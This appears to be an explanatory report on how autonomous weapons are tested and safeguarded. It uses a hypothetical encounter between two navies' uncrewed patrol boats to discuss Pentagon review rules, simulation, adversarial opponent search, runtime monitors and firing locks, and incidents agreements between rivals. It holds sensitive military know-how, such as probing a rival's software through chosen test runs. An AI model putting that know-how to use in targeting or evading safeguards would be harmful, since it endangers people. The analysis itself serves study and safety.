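With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before fielding. They check that its tests cover realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. If the expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The Excalibur shell's hit rate halved every few weeks or months once Russia began jamming it, so an autonomous weapon facing similar countermeasures could need a new review almost immediately after passing one.

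Before fielding a weapon, the officials also want a demonstration that programmers can change its software quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in use. This is a sensible precaution, and it implies that the officials expect tests to miss some of that behaviour.

If Navy A were American, its patrol boat might not need the senior review. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against equipment rather than people, and Navy B's uncrewed boat would count as equipment. But the operator must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Navy A's supervisor has only twenty seconds, so someone would have to test whether that is long enough. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in urgent cases. Weapons exempted or waived from the review must still be tested.

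Testers also have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", a term that fits the fight between the two boats fairly well. The directive doesn't specify how, though, and a tester could arguably comply by studying only how the parts of a single weapon affect one another.

Its definition of an unintended engagement, which covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, leaves another gap. Navy A wrote a rule to fire at vessels that charge, and its boat fired under that rule, so a lawyer could argue that the engagement was intended. It would still be unintended escalation, because nobody chose to start a fight. A test programme that counted only unintended engagements might therefore pass the boat.

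The wording may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) called for clearer definitions, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

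CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would affect what testers examine. Otherwise, Navy A could test its boat thoroughly and still overlook a program ashore that identifies hostile vessels for the boat.

### Starting with simulation

The Department of Defense's main advice on how to meet the standard is its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It recommends testing small parts first, such as a camera and the software that recognises targets in its pictures, then groups of components, complete vehicles and finally teams of vehicles.

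Militaries start with small tests because nobody can test every way a complete system might interact with the world. If an encounter between two boats has ten features, such as speed, angle and visibility, each with five possible settings, there are $5^{10}$ combinations, or almost ten million, not counting the other boat's decisions.

Simulation can cover many of these combinations, and the department describes examining trillions of scenarios faster than real time. However, some control software runs properly only in real time. If Navy A's software has this limit and an encounter lasts a minute, one simulator can run 1,440 encounters a day. The 300,000 clean trials needed to show a rate below one in 100,000 would then take 208 days on one simulator, or about two days on a hundred.

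The department recommends running the system's actual software in a government-owned simulator, so that the developer doesn't evaluate its own system. The government may need to negotiate access to that software in the contract. With the software in the simulator, Navy A can predict well how its own boat would behave in a given situation.

Testers use the cheap simulations to choose conditions for expensive tests. The Department of Defense advises them to drop conditions in which the system will clearly fail or easily succeed, since they learn little from repeating those tests. This works well for choosing which kinds of fog to test a camera in, but it is riskier when the outcome depends on an enemy's decisions. If the simulated Navy B boat always turns away when warned, a meeting at 900 metres in calm water looks like an easy success, and testers may drop it even though the real boats would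 fight.

At one point the department claims that simulation can address "all operational conditions and edge cases". This is hard to reconcile with its warnings that there are too many possible interactions to manage and that a simulation's assumptions may leave gaps.

Because the Pentagon's 2024 manual ties accreditation to a stated use, Navy A could ask for several narrow accreditations of its simulation. To get the simulation accredited for predicting how its own boat turns, it would compare simulated turns with turns at sea. The guidebook advises comparing the spread of results as well as the average. Suppose the simulated boat always takes 12 seconds to turn around, while the real one takes 12 on average but sometimes 16. The averages match, but during a 16-second turn, a boat approaching at 40 knots travels about 80 metres farther than it would during the simulated turn.

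An official should refuse to accredit the same simulation for forecasting Navy B's decisions, because there are no data to check the forecasts against. The official could reasonably accredit it for finding dangerous encounters to investigate further.

### Real boats and simulated enemies

Live-virtual-constructive testing mixes real equipment, simulators with people at the controls, and fully simulated forces. The department recommends starting with mostly simulated elements and replacing them with real ones as the weapon matures. Navy A could eventually put its real boat to sea and feed the boat's computer the radar track of a simulated enemy, which could charge at 80 knots without endangering anyone.

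Before the boat goes to sea, testers run its software on its actual processor to check that it makes decisions in time. They may also test the software on a substitute vehicle first, and Navy A might use a cheap speedboat. In aviation, the Department of Defense describes a progression from computer models of flight to small, cheap drones and then to fighter substitutes such as the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the dogfight tests.

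Mixed tests are particularly good at revealing problems between people and machines. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds to recognise a mistake may stop the boat in time in a simulator but fail at sea, where the radio link adds six seconds. If supervisors stop the boat in time in all of 59 independent trials, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. This bound depends on how fast the other boat charges, how confusing the situation looks and how many other boats the supervisor is watching, but not on why the other boat is charging.

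Even in a test on real water, the simulated enemy follows Navy A's assumptions. Its radar track may also go straight to the computer, bypassing the antenna, so the test would miss the effects of clutter and jamming. Connecting the systems can also introduce errors. The department notes that simulation platforms such as Unity and Unreal Engine handle rotation differently. A mistake in converting between them could make a boat turning away from its rival appear to be turning towards it.

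### Which enemies to build

Adversarial testing uses simulated enemy forces, some controlled by AI, to look for weaknesses. The Department of Defense wants testers to repeat it, varying the attacks and building on what earlier rounds revealed. It warns that assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. The department's chart of testing problems and methods sensibly does not list adversarial testing as a remedy for poor test coverage. Simulated attacks can find faults, but if none succeed, that doesn't show that the testers have covered what Navy B might do.

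Navy A can still do better than listing its officers' best guesses. Suppose its boat does four things that another vessel can notice: it turns towards the vessel, follows it, switches on weapon-aiming radar and turns away. A simulated vessel can respond to each in one of five ways, none of which involves firing a weapon: retreating, stopping, holding its course, jamming or accelerating towards the boat. That makes $5^4$, or 625, possible opponents.

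Navy A could run each of the 625 opponents 1,000 times, with different speeds and sea states, in about a week at 100,000 runs a night. Of these opponents, 125 accelerate when the boat switches on its weapon-aiming radar, so the fatal sequence would probably turn up on the first night, even if nobody had guessed that Navy B had written such a rule.

The approach becomes impractical as the opponents become more complicated. If each response can also depend on what Navy A's boat did just before, there are 16 situations instead of four, and $5^{16}$ opponents, or about 150 billion. Running each one once would take more than 4,000 years, so Navy A has to search selectively. It can, for example, train an attacker against its own software, as researchers did with KataGo, or use opponents that outside teams have written.

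Automated tools can also map the boat's own behaviour. Some search for outliers, or results far from the usual pattern. Others search for boundaries, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in response. Suppose closing speed partly determines whether Navy A's boat fires, and the software is too complicated for anyone to read the threshold from the code. Testers could try 25 knots, halfway between 10 and 40, and then keep halving the range that contains the change. Nine runs would locate the threshold to within a tenth of a knot, while testing at every tenth of a knot would take about 300.

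In practice the threshold may shift with the waves or the angle of approach, so the search takes more runs than this. The search still helps testers decide what to test in their limited time at sea. It also supports a conditional prediction about Navy A's boat and may uncover a threshold that nobody intended. However, it can't vary anything the testers left out of the simulation.

The department also recommends failure-path testing, in which testers supply invalid inputs, cut network links or exhaust the computer's memory. One such test, giving a navigation program a position on the international date line, might have revealed the F-22 fault. Some failures found this way will be false alarms because they could never happen at sea.

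Another tool examines source code to find inputs that lead to an unacceptable decision. Navy A could use it to look for sensor readings that would make its system fire at a vessel that posed no threat. This search requires no assumptions about Navy B. Navy A would still have to determine whether Navy B's boat, a wave, or a fishing vessel could produce those readings.

### Putting the evidence together

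An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. The Department of Defense recommends starting the case early and revising it as results arrive, because no single testing method provides enough evidence.

A simple case for Navy A's boat might contain five claims, with the results that would stop fielding agreed in advance:

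| Claim | Evidence | Result that stops fielding |
|---|---|---|
| The boat's computer makes decisions in time | Runs on its actual processor | A decision later than the agreed limit |
| A supervisor can stop a mistaken shot | Mixed live and simulated trials | More failures than the agreed rate allows |
| The boat doesn't fire at vessels that would not have attacked | The 625 opponents, a trained attacker and outside teams' entries | One repeatable case, however odd the opponent |
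| The boat can't fire without a person's release | Bench tests and a mathematical proof | One unauthorised shot |
| Navy B's boat behaves like one of the tested opponents | Incomplete intelligence | Nobody can test this before a meeting |

Navy A can apply the third stopping rule because it wrote the simulated opponents and so knows whether each one would have attacked. The rule is strict. Nobody knows what Navy B has built, so the oddness of a simulated boat is a poor reason to dismiss a failure it caused, though the developers will probably object that no sane navy would build such a boat.

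The last claim limits confidence in the whole argument. Suppose officials are 99% confident in each of the first four claims and 60% confident in the last. If the boat is safe only when all five are true, their overall confidence can't exceed 60% and might be as low as 56%. Running more simulations to test the first four claims won't raise the 60% limit. The case is useful because it makes the missing evidence hard to overlook, but it can't turn a guess about Navy B into a prediction or a bound.

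Britain has relied on such arguments for longer. Under its defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, contractors submit a safety case for a given use in a given operating environment. The Pentagon's guidebook describes assurance cases as good practice that may not suit every program, and one method it recommends for machine-learning systems, AMLAS, comes from the University of York. Britain has stricter rules for presenting the argument, but a British contractor would have no better evidence about Navy B's software than an American one.

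In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both countries have endorsed a 2023 declaration that calls for rigorous testing of military AI. Russia and China have not, so Britain and the United States cannot assume that Russian or Chinese weapons have passed comparable tests.

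### Limits on what remains untested

Nobody can test the last claim in advance, so Navy A has to limit what its boat may do if the claim is false. It can do this through runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor on the boat can override the main control software when that software leaves set limits. A safety system of this kind let engineers try new agents quickly on the X-62A. The Department of Defense likewise values runtime assurance in testing because testers can explore riskier behaviour if something reliable will take over.

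The monitor on Navy A's boat could serve as a firing lock that only a person can release. Testers could send the lock one unauthorised firing command a second on a workbench. If it blocked all 300,000 commands sent over three and a half days, its failure rate for such commands would be below one in 100,000. A mathematical proof could cover every state in a model of the lock. The department notes that such proofs become expensive for large systems and don't suit every interaction with the physical world, which is a good reason to keep the lock simple.

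If the enemy can't tamper with the lock, this bound is the strongest assurance in the programme, because it doesn't depend on a model of the enemy. A person could still release a shot by mistake.

Other limits still depend on some assumptions about the enemy. The department says that defining the safe boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Suppose the monitor has to keep Navy A's boat at least 300 metres from any other vessel, and the boat needs 12 seconds to turn around. A rival approaching at 40 knots covers about 240 metres in that time, so the monitor must begin the turn at about 540 metres, even ignoring the distance its own boat travels. Against an 80-knot rival, it must begin at about 780 metres. Navy A therefore needs to know Navy B's top speed, though that is much easier to observe than a rule in Navy B's software.

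A limit can also depend on a sensor whose readings the enemy can falsify. If the monitor allows the boat to operate only inside a certain area, false GPS signals could prevent the monitor from detecting that the boat has left.

When behaviour falls outside the tests, Navy A could keep the weapon-aiming radar off, withdraw the boat and ask a supervisor what to do. It could also put an expiry date on the boat's approval, or end the approval early if Navy B's boat starts behaving differently. These limits make a mistaken shot less likely but the loss of the boat more likely, because Navy B may learn to drive it away by acting strangely. The Department of Defense accepts that there is a trade-off, and its directive does not require commanders to minimise risk by never engaging a target. Navy A's leaders have to decide how many boats, or how much water, they would give up to avoid starting a fight.

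### Fewer testers and a new command

Someone independent has to check whether the opponents in these tests are realistic. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, does part of that job. It approves operational test plans for the weapons it oversees and evaluates whether those weapons have passed realistic tests, including tests of potential enemy action.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The armed services run most tests themselves, so this doesn't mean half as many tests, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to question a test in which the simulated enemy always turns away.

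Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy puts more emphasis on simulation. One of its projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and tie it more closely to development and operations. That month he also told the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, an order that implied a reassessment of earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

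The US Air Force plans to use AI agents on both sides of its wargames. This would allow many more games, but an Air Force official has admitted that its models don't represent the fog of war well, meaning commanders' uncertainty about what is happening. This is a serious omission for the patrol boats, because their fight begins when each boat misreads the other. A game where both sides see the situation clearly might never produce that fight. The agent playing the enemy is also still an opponent model, even if it is more inventive than a fixed script.

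The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability. The approved mission, which doesn't mention testing, is to build affordable uncrewed forces rapidly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The command still needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

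A single command could help testers by collecting reports of odd behaviour from all the services and sending them back to the simulators. It could also pressure testers to rush their work to meet an October deadline.

### Learning before or after fielding

Officials who want to field weapons faster argue that delay is dangerous too. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the counter-drone task force would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat was changing quickly. In November Hegseth issued a corrected memo aimed at the long approval processes for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). These orders don't cover autonomous weapons in general, but the reasoning applies more widely.

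The record from Ukraine shows that an enemy can halve a weapon's hit rate in 12 days, so a weapon may no longer work by the end of a two-year test programme, even if the tests measured it accurately. The Department of Defense accepts that testers often can't finish testing complex autonomous systems before deployment, and that many of the worst failures are very rare. It therefore recommends that testing continue after fielding, with constant monitoring and red teams that attack the weapons in service.

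Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in June 2026 to a hurried rewrite of Directive 3000.09. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding or compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that his concerns included harm to American troops and allies. According to his office, he also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed enemy attempts to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to make the United States lose its foreign bases and overflight rights. An enemy could trigger a known fault on purpose, as with the zigzag approach.

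Fielding weapons a few at a time reduces that danger but also delays the discovery of faults. Suppose Navy A's boats have an unknown fault that causes a shooting in one of every 1,000 meetings, on average, and each boat meets Navy B's boats ten times a year. If Navy A fields 100 boats at once, the chance of at least one shooting in the first year is about 63%. With five boats it is about 5%, but the fault would take 20 years, on average, to appear.

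Whether a navy can risk learning from such failures depends mostly on how much harm the first one could do. A drone that misses its target in an existing war may waste a few thousand dollars, and its operators can try something different the next day. Navy A's boat patrols in peacetime, so its first failure could start the war. The case for speed is much weaker for Navy A, and weaker still if every boat runs the same software, because they could all fail in the same way on the same day.

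Navy A could take a middle course between these extremes. It could field 100 boats quickly with their firing locks on, have the software record when it would have fired, and have people review each case. The navy could then learn from every false alarm without a boat firing a shot. Anduril's Altius drones already work in a similar way. They can find and track targets by themselves, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 company account reported by Just Security.

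The records would be much better evidence about Navy B than anything from a simulator, but they would mostly describe quiet patrols. Navy B might also behave more boldly towards boats it knew could not fire by themselves. And the locks might come off in a crisis. In RAND's wargame about East Asia, players gave their machines more autonomy as a signal of resolve. A navy that did the same would remove its locks just when Navy B was most likely to do something the records didn't contain.

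## Proposals for testing and safeguards shared between rivals

Navy A can test almost everything about its own boat at home, but good evidence about Navy B's boat has to come from Navy B, which can provide some without handing over its code. Each of the 625 simulated opponents in the last section has one of five responses to each of four actions, and 256 of them never accelerate towards Navy A's boat. If Navy B truthfully announced that its boat never does this, Navy A could rule out the other 369, including every opponent that charges at a radar. Navy A would still not know which of the 256 it faced.

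An announcement like this is a confidence-building measure, a step states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended war. Unlike arms control, it doesn't require anyone to give up a weapon. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out a range of such measures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), as ideas to examine rather than recommendations. Thomas Shugart worked out a version for American and Chinese uncrewed ships and aircraft in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). The measures differ considerably in how much each side would have to reveal.

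### Sharing test methods

A navy reveals least if it publishes how it tests its weapons but not the results. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that governments could describe their testing processes, agree on international standards and share civilian research on AI safety. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It urges other countries to carry them out but keeps its own reviews private.

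Both patrol boats worked as designed, so a standard that only made each boat more reliable would not prevent their fight, but one that listed opponents to test against might. If the list included boats that charge at radars and boats that fire at charging vessels, each navy would discover in its own tests that these behaviors lead to a fight, without learning how the other navy's boat actually behaves.

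Horowitz and Scharre accept that nobody could enforce or verify common standards, so cheating would be easy. A navy that suspects its rival of cutting corners also has a reason to do the same. If the measure succeeds, the enemy's weapons will work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a reliable enemy is more dangerous than an accident-prone one. For boats that meet in peacetime, the accident-prone enemy is probably worse.

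### Declaring what a boat will do

A country could also announce how its machines will behave. Horowitz and Scharre suggest it could declare that an autonomous ship will fire back if fired upon. If every country said this, and no machine fired first, the result could be stable. They compare it to a driver who announces he will keep to the right and suggests that everyone else do the same. Under this policy, Navy A would have to drop its rule about firing at 500 metres. The two boats might then collide, but neither would open fire.

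The drawback is that the enemy gets the first shot. Shugart points out that in naval missile combat, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins. If a first shot disables a boat 80% of the time, Navy A's boat could fire back after only one attack in five. Navy A might accept that risk for an uncrewed boat but is unlikely to accept it for a crewed destroyer.

Some declarations are easier for Navy A to check than others. Shugart thinks states can verify an uncrewed craft's position, movements, lights, broadcasts and everyday conduct, but can't readily verify whether it is under remote control or what its software will do in an extreme situation. If Navy B promises that its boat turns right when it meets another vessel head-on, every such meeting tests that promise. But Navy A will learn that a promise never to fire first was false only when the boat fires first.

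Navy A could try to find out sooner by provoking the boat. Shugart warns that an adversary may force an uncrewed system to react to observe its programming, which he calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". Navy B could not tell an honest check from a search for weaknesses, because Navy A would do the same things in either case.

The two navies could instead schedule the provocations. Once a month, the boats could run through an agreed list of approaches, with their firing locks on and both supervisors on the radio. This would give Navy A live data about software that Navy B wrote. But Navy B could load a less aggressive program for the trial, so the method would be more useful for finding honest mistakes than for detecting cheating.

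### Markings and closed waters

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. Fighter pilots already do something like this when they tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. That signal is believable because the missiles are really there, but a light that means "autonomous" doesn't prove that the craft carrying it is autonomous.

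Such a light would do little to help the patrol boats. Navy B's boat might detect that a machine was tracking it, but it would still charge at the radar unless Navy B had written a different rule for machines. A boat can also switch from remote control to autonomy when its radio link fails, so its marking would have to change at the same time. Either navy might display a false marking if it expected the other side to give autonomous boats more room. Horowitz and Scharre add that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, and that a signal the other side trusts but misreads could be worse than none.

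Shugart recommends a signal to show that an operator has lost control of a boat, and this would be more useful. Navy A would know to keep clear and that the boat's odd behaviour might not be deliberate. But a navy could also send the signal just before a deliberate attack.

Navies could also keep autonomous boats out of agreed areas. If the two patrol boats never come within a kilometre of each other, Navy A's warning rule never operates. This limits the risk without requiring a model of Navy B's software, as long as both boats stay out of those areas. Navy A could use radar to check whether a boat it detects has crossed a line, but Shugart notes that uncrewed craft can be small and hard to detect, which makes them difficult to count.

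Getting governments to agree to closed areas is difficult. The most dangerous waters are those that both countries claim, and a government may fear that withdrawing its boats will weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore think closed areas are most promising where the two sides already accept that a dispute exists and have ways to keep their forces apart. The navies might also take turns, with Navy A's boats patrolling on odd dates and Navy B's on even ones. That would keep the boats apart without deciding who owns the water.

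### An incidents agreement

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their warships, set out how ships should communicate, and provided for regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre propose an equivalent for autonomous systems, an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It could include rules for encounters, notice of deployments in disputed areas, and a hotline.

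The approach suits machines because the rules apply to outward behaviour, which other navies can see without seeing the code. Similarly, from the Middle Ages, captains of warships and privateers operated far from anyone who could give them orders, and prize law governed which ships they could attack and how they had to treat the crews.

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014, already has a rule that covers the patrol boats' problem. It advises commanders to avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radars at ships they meet, which is what Navy A's boat does as a warning. A new agreement could extend the rule to autonomous boats and add another against accelerating towards a foreign warship. Either rule would prevent the fight if the navy whose boats now break it complied.

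Suppose the two rules fail independently, each in 5% of the meetings where it matters. Both then fail in $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ of those meetings, or one in 400. In a crisis, though, both navies might loosen their rules at the same time. If each rule then fails half the time, both fail in one meeting in four.

An agreement could also make ordinary testing more informative. In the earlier example, 10% of Navy B's behaviour lay outside Navy A's tests, and the true failure rate could be as high as 5.9%. If standard manoeuvres cut that share to 2%, and everything else stayed the same, the figure would fall to about 2%:

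$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 1.98\%$$

Here Navy A's tests haven't improved at all. Navy B's boat has become more like the boats in them.

The record of such agreements is mixed but fairly encouraging. Shugart reports that the 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near misses without ending them, and Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships again in the 1980s. China and the United States signed maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014, yet dangerous encounters have continued. India and China already had border agreements when their troops fought in 2020. The agreements didn't prevent deaths, but the soldiers mostly fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

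No agreement of this kind can stop a government that wants an incident. Shugart doubts that one would have prevented the March 2023 collision over the Black Sea, in which a Russian military aircraft interfered with an American Reaper drone and hit it. He also thinks governments may set the rules aside in a serious crisis, partly because uncrewed craft let them apply pressure without risking lives.

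His draft measures for the United States and China accordingly let either side exempt its uncrewed systems at any time, except from a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. Announcing an exemption would still give the other side useful information. If Navy B suspended the rules, Navy A would know that its records of Navy B's ordinary behaviour no longer applied, and could switch its firing locks on or bring its boats home.

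A hotline is too slow to stop a fight that starts within twenty seconds, but it could help afterwards, when each government has to decide whether the other meant to shoot. Regular consultations could also cover near misses, such as a boat that broke off its charge at 520 metres. But Shugart observes that China seems to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, so it may not answer the hotline in a crisis.

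### What markets have that navies lack

Trading firms also keep their programs secret, but regulators have found ways to have them tested. Under the European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, a firm must test a trading program before using it and after any substantial change. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Trading venues must provide test facilities and be able to halt trading when a price moves too far too quickly. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes.

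In these test facilities, a firm can check that its program handles the venue's messages properly and copes with simulated turmoil. The facilities don't contain other firms' programs, though, so the program first interacts with rivals' code in the real market. European regulators haven't solved this problem, but they have added halts and penalties for when testing misses something.

| Market safeguard | Patrol-boat equivalent | Who has to run it |
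|---|---|---|
| Testing a program before use | Tests at home | Each navy alone |
| Cancelling all of one's own orders | A firing lock | Each navy alone |
| A venue's test facility | Agreed signals and manoeuvres to test against | Both navies together |
| A trading halt | An agreed distance at which both boats stop and hold fire | Both navies together |
| Demanding records and punishing offenders | Inspecting software logs after a shooting | A referee |

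A trading halt works because every order passes through the exchange, which can stop everyone at the same moment. No one can do that at sea, but two navies could agree on a trigger that both boats can measure for themselves. For example, both boats could stop and hold fire whenever they come within 700 metres of each other. If one radar reads 20 metres too high and the gap is closing at 40 knots, one boat will stop about a second after the other, which hardly matters. The trading firms' programs had no such common trigger in the 2010 crash.

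A referee is still necessary when someone cheats. A trader who ignores a halt gains nothing because the exchange won't accept the order, but a boat that ignores the agreed distance can fire on one that has stopped. Without a referee, the agreement would at least let Navy A use its own radar recordings to show that the other boat had broken a known rule. Lawfare makes a related point about military technology in general: states can lie more easily when there are no rules of the road to hold them to.

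### Putting both programs in one simulator

Navies would disclose the most by giving their software to a neutral body that ran the two programs against each other, but this is the only arrangement discussed here that could predict an encounter. If the encounter would lead to shooting, the simulation would probably show it within minutes. Horowitz and Scharre propose shared testing standards, which is a much smaller step than shared tests.

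Each navy could submit a sealed program that takes in simulated radar readings and sends out steering, radar and firing commands. The neutral body wouldn't need to read the code and could report only whether either boat fired.

Even those answers would leak information. Navy A could submit probes instead of its real software, choosing each one so that the answer eliminated half of the remaining possibilities. Since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, ten well-chosen runs could be enough to pick out Navy B's program from the 625. The researchers who beat KataGo were similarly able to test their attack against it repeatedly. The neutral body would have to limit the number of entries, which would also limit how much honest navies could learn.

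Navy B could cheat by submitting a peaceful program and running a different one on its boats. The neutral body could keep a digital fingerprint of the submitted version, but inspectors would have to board the boats to check that the installed software matched it. Every update would also need a new submission, even if a navy updated its software monthly.

Cryptographic methods let two parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other or anyone else. With these, the navies wouldn't have to trust a neutral body with their code. But the results would still reveal some information about that code, and either navy could still submit a false program.

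The navies could instead share a small component, as airliners already do. When two airliners get too close, their collision-avoidance systems exchange radio messages so that one displays an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The airlines don't have to disclose anything else about their aircraft. Two navies could install the same collision-avoidance rules in their boats and test them together, while keeping their targeting software secret. This would prevent some accidents, but a navy, unlike an airline, might occasionally want a collision.

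### Whether disclosure helps the enemy

Sceptics can cite Scharre's own 2016 warning that an enemy can exploit a machine whose reactions it knows. If Navy B announces that its boat won't charge at radars, Navy A can aim a radar, and perhaps a missile, at the boat whenever it likes.

Rules that put a weapon at a disadvantage also tend to be abandoned in war. In the First World War, submarines could attack ships very effectively, but complying with prize law meant surfacing, where they were easy to destroy, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre raise this example as a problem for their own proposal, and it is a good reason to expect little from an incidents agreement once a war has begun.

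According to Shugart, China tends to think that verifying compliance favours the stronger side, and some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused arms-control inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society. Chinese officials tend to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments hope that verification will build trust. Rules that each navy can check with its own radar and cameras avoid part of this dispute because neither side has to admit inspectors.

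The reply to the sceptics is that a navy can announce a limit on its boat's behaviour without explaining how the boat works. Navy A would learn that Navy B's boat never charges, but nothing about its sensors, weapons, target selection or wartime programming. Each side also gives up less when both accept limits than when one does so alone. Navy B's boat charges at radars because its owners fear missiles, so Navy B would give up much less by ruling out charges if Navy A agreed at the same time not to aim radars at the boat.

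This reply works better for some limits than for others. A rule that makes a boat move gives the enemy a way to steer it. If Navy A announced that its boat always keeps 300 metres from other vessels, Navy B could force it out of the disputed water with a few fishing boats. A ban on aiming radars is much harder to exploit, because Navy B can't use it to steer the boat. In peacetime, the case for announcing most of the limits that would have prevented the fight between the patrol boats seems stronger than the sceptics' case against it.

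### Where diplomacy stands

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. An expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and a review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that seven countries had proposed negotiating binding rules, and that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to the idea. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

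The conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m., but both had been removed by 3:30 a.m. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

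A treaty might not have done much to prevent the fight between the patrol boats. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would have stopped it, but a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Stop Killer Robots wants, would not apply to two boats with nobody aboard.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produces non-binding statements. The statement from the latest summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, covers robust testing and the sharing of information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed even this modest version of sharing test methods. The list in *A Coruña Declaration*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45, while more than 60 countries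 endorsed the previous summit's text. It was the first REAIM statement that neither the United States nor China endorsed, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought it unclear whether there would be another summit.

China and the United States have made some progress in private. According to Just Security, China refused to support the September 2024 REAIM text mainly because of its language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Yet two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that people should keep control of such decisions, so a refusal at a summit doesn't rule out a bilateral deal. But their statement did not cover conventional weapons or how either country tests them.

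Work on ordinary shipping has advanced further. The International Maritime Organization has agreed its first safety code for autonomous ships, according to Ocean News' *Global Cooperation Brings Breakthrough on First International Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Code*. The code is voluntary and meant for merchant vessels, but it begins to address questions such as how a ship with no crew can keep a look-out. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* lists keeping a look-out among the duties written for crewed vessels. Shugart thinks agreements on uncrewed warships are most likely to succeed if they build on existing rules like these.

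Two navies could extend those rules to their patrol boats without waiting for 128 states to agree, though the negotiations might still be slow. The American and Soviet governments took five years to negotiate the 1972 agreement. If Navy B updated its boat's software every month, it would produce 60 versions in that time, but a rule about how the boat behaves would apply to all of them.
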